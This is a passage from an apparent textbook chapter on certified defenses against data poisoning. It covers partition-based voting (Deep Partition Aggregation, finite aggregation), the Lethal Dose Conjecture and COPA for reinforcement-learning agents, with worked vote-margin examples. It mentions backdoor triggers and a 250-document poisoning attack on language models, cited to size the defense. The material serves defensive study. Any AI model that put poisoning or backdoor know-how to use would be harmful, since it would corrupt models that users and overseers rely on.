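A defender who controls training can instead limit the influence of any one example. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new input.

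A fixed rule assigns each example to a part by its content alone. For images, the rule can be to add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder. Adding an example therefore cannot move any other example to a different part, and it affects only one of the $k$ models. Training must also be repeatable, so the defender sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random numbers.

Suppose that 1,000 models vote 620 to 380 for "stop sign" over "speed limit". In the worst case, each inserted example turns one model, which takes a vote from "stop sign" and gives it to "speed limit". After 119 insertions, the vote is still 501 to 499. One more would produce a tie, which a fixed rule decides. In general, if $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the answer cannot change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

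$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives 119 if ties favour "speed limit" and 120 if they favour "stop sign". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the guarantee covers only 59 or 60 altered examples.

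Unlike filters that delete outliers, voting requires no assumption about what the poison looks like or what the attacker knows. The guarantee also covers removing examples from data that may already be poisoned. If the 620 to 380 vote came from such data, removing any 119 examples would not have changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong, since the guarantee covers only whether it would change.

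Voting can also protect against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), if the trigger does not fool models trained without poison. A trigger that does fool them works as an ordinary adversarial example, and protecting the training data cannot help.

Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. The table shows how many changes the guarantee covered for at least half of the test images.

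| Data set | Inserted or deleted images | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | Over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

In the attacks on CIFAR-10 described in earlier sections, feature collision altered 50 training images and gradient matching altered 500. The guarantee covers only nine insertions or four altered images. Voting may still stop the larger attacks in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

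The guarantee is weak on CIFAR-10 because splitting the training data among many models makes each one less accurate. The number of tolerated insertions cannot exceed half the number of models, so a stronger guarantee requires more models, each trained on less data. Tolerating 500 insertions on MNIST takes at least 1,000 models, each with about 60 of the 60,000 training digits, which is enough to recognise digits fairly well. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models would get only 50 photographs each, or about five per class.

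In the version for changed labels, every model trains on all the images but gets only its own share of the labels. Its accuracy on MNIST was over 93%, while ordinary networks exceed 99%. Training many models on all the images also multiplies the computation required. In the standard version, the models together process the data only once per pass, so training need not take much more computation than usual, but the defender has to store every model and run all of them for each prediction.

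The drawback would be far greater for a language model. A guarantee against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' attack requires at least 500 models, even if they all agree. If those models evenly split the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model in that study, each would get about 520 million.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan. But such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs about $n$ clean examples to do a task well, then no method can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a data set of size $N$. If so, voting among the most data-efficient learners is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

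### Voting among agents

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to agents that learn from recorded episodes. The defender divides whole episodes into groups, trains a policy on each group, and has the policies vote on every action. If a poisoned episode can change only one policy, inserting $K$ such episodes cannot change the chosen action when it leads by more than $2K$ votes. This guarantee matters most in critical states, such as when a car has to brake for a pedestrian.

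The lead is often smallest in those states. In Pong, for example, one bad move as the ball reaches the paddle loses the point. Wu and colleagues therefore also add up votes over several recent steps, since the best action often stays the same from one step to the next. Suppose 50 policies choose between two actions. At the current step they vote 27 to 23, which tolerates only one poisoned episode. If the votes at the three previous steps were 40 to 10, 42 to 8 and 43 to 7, the total is 152 to 48. A poisoned episode can now change one policy's vote at all four steps and shrink the lead by 8, so the choice tolerates at least 12. Another version chooses the number of steps separately each time to maximize the average lead.

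A stable action in one state does not guarantee a good result, because a single changed action can lead the agent into states it would not otherwise visit. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower bound on the total reward. They work out which actions a given amount of poison could produce in each state, follow the resulting paths, and take the worst outcome. For simple voting, this gives the exact worst case. With a fixed window of several steps, finding the exact worst case is NP-complete, so they compute a more conservative bound.

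In tests with three environments and three learning algorithms, adding up votes over time made the guarantees considerably stronger, though their strength varied with the environment and the algorithm. The guarantees assume that nobody interferes with the agent at test time, so they don't cover a trigger that appears while the agent acts. They also require a fixed set of recordings, because one poisoned episode could influence all the data an online learner collects afterwards.
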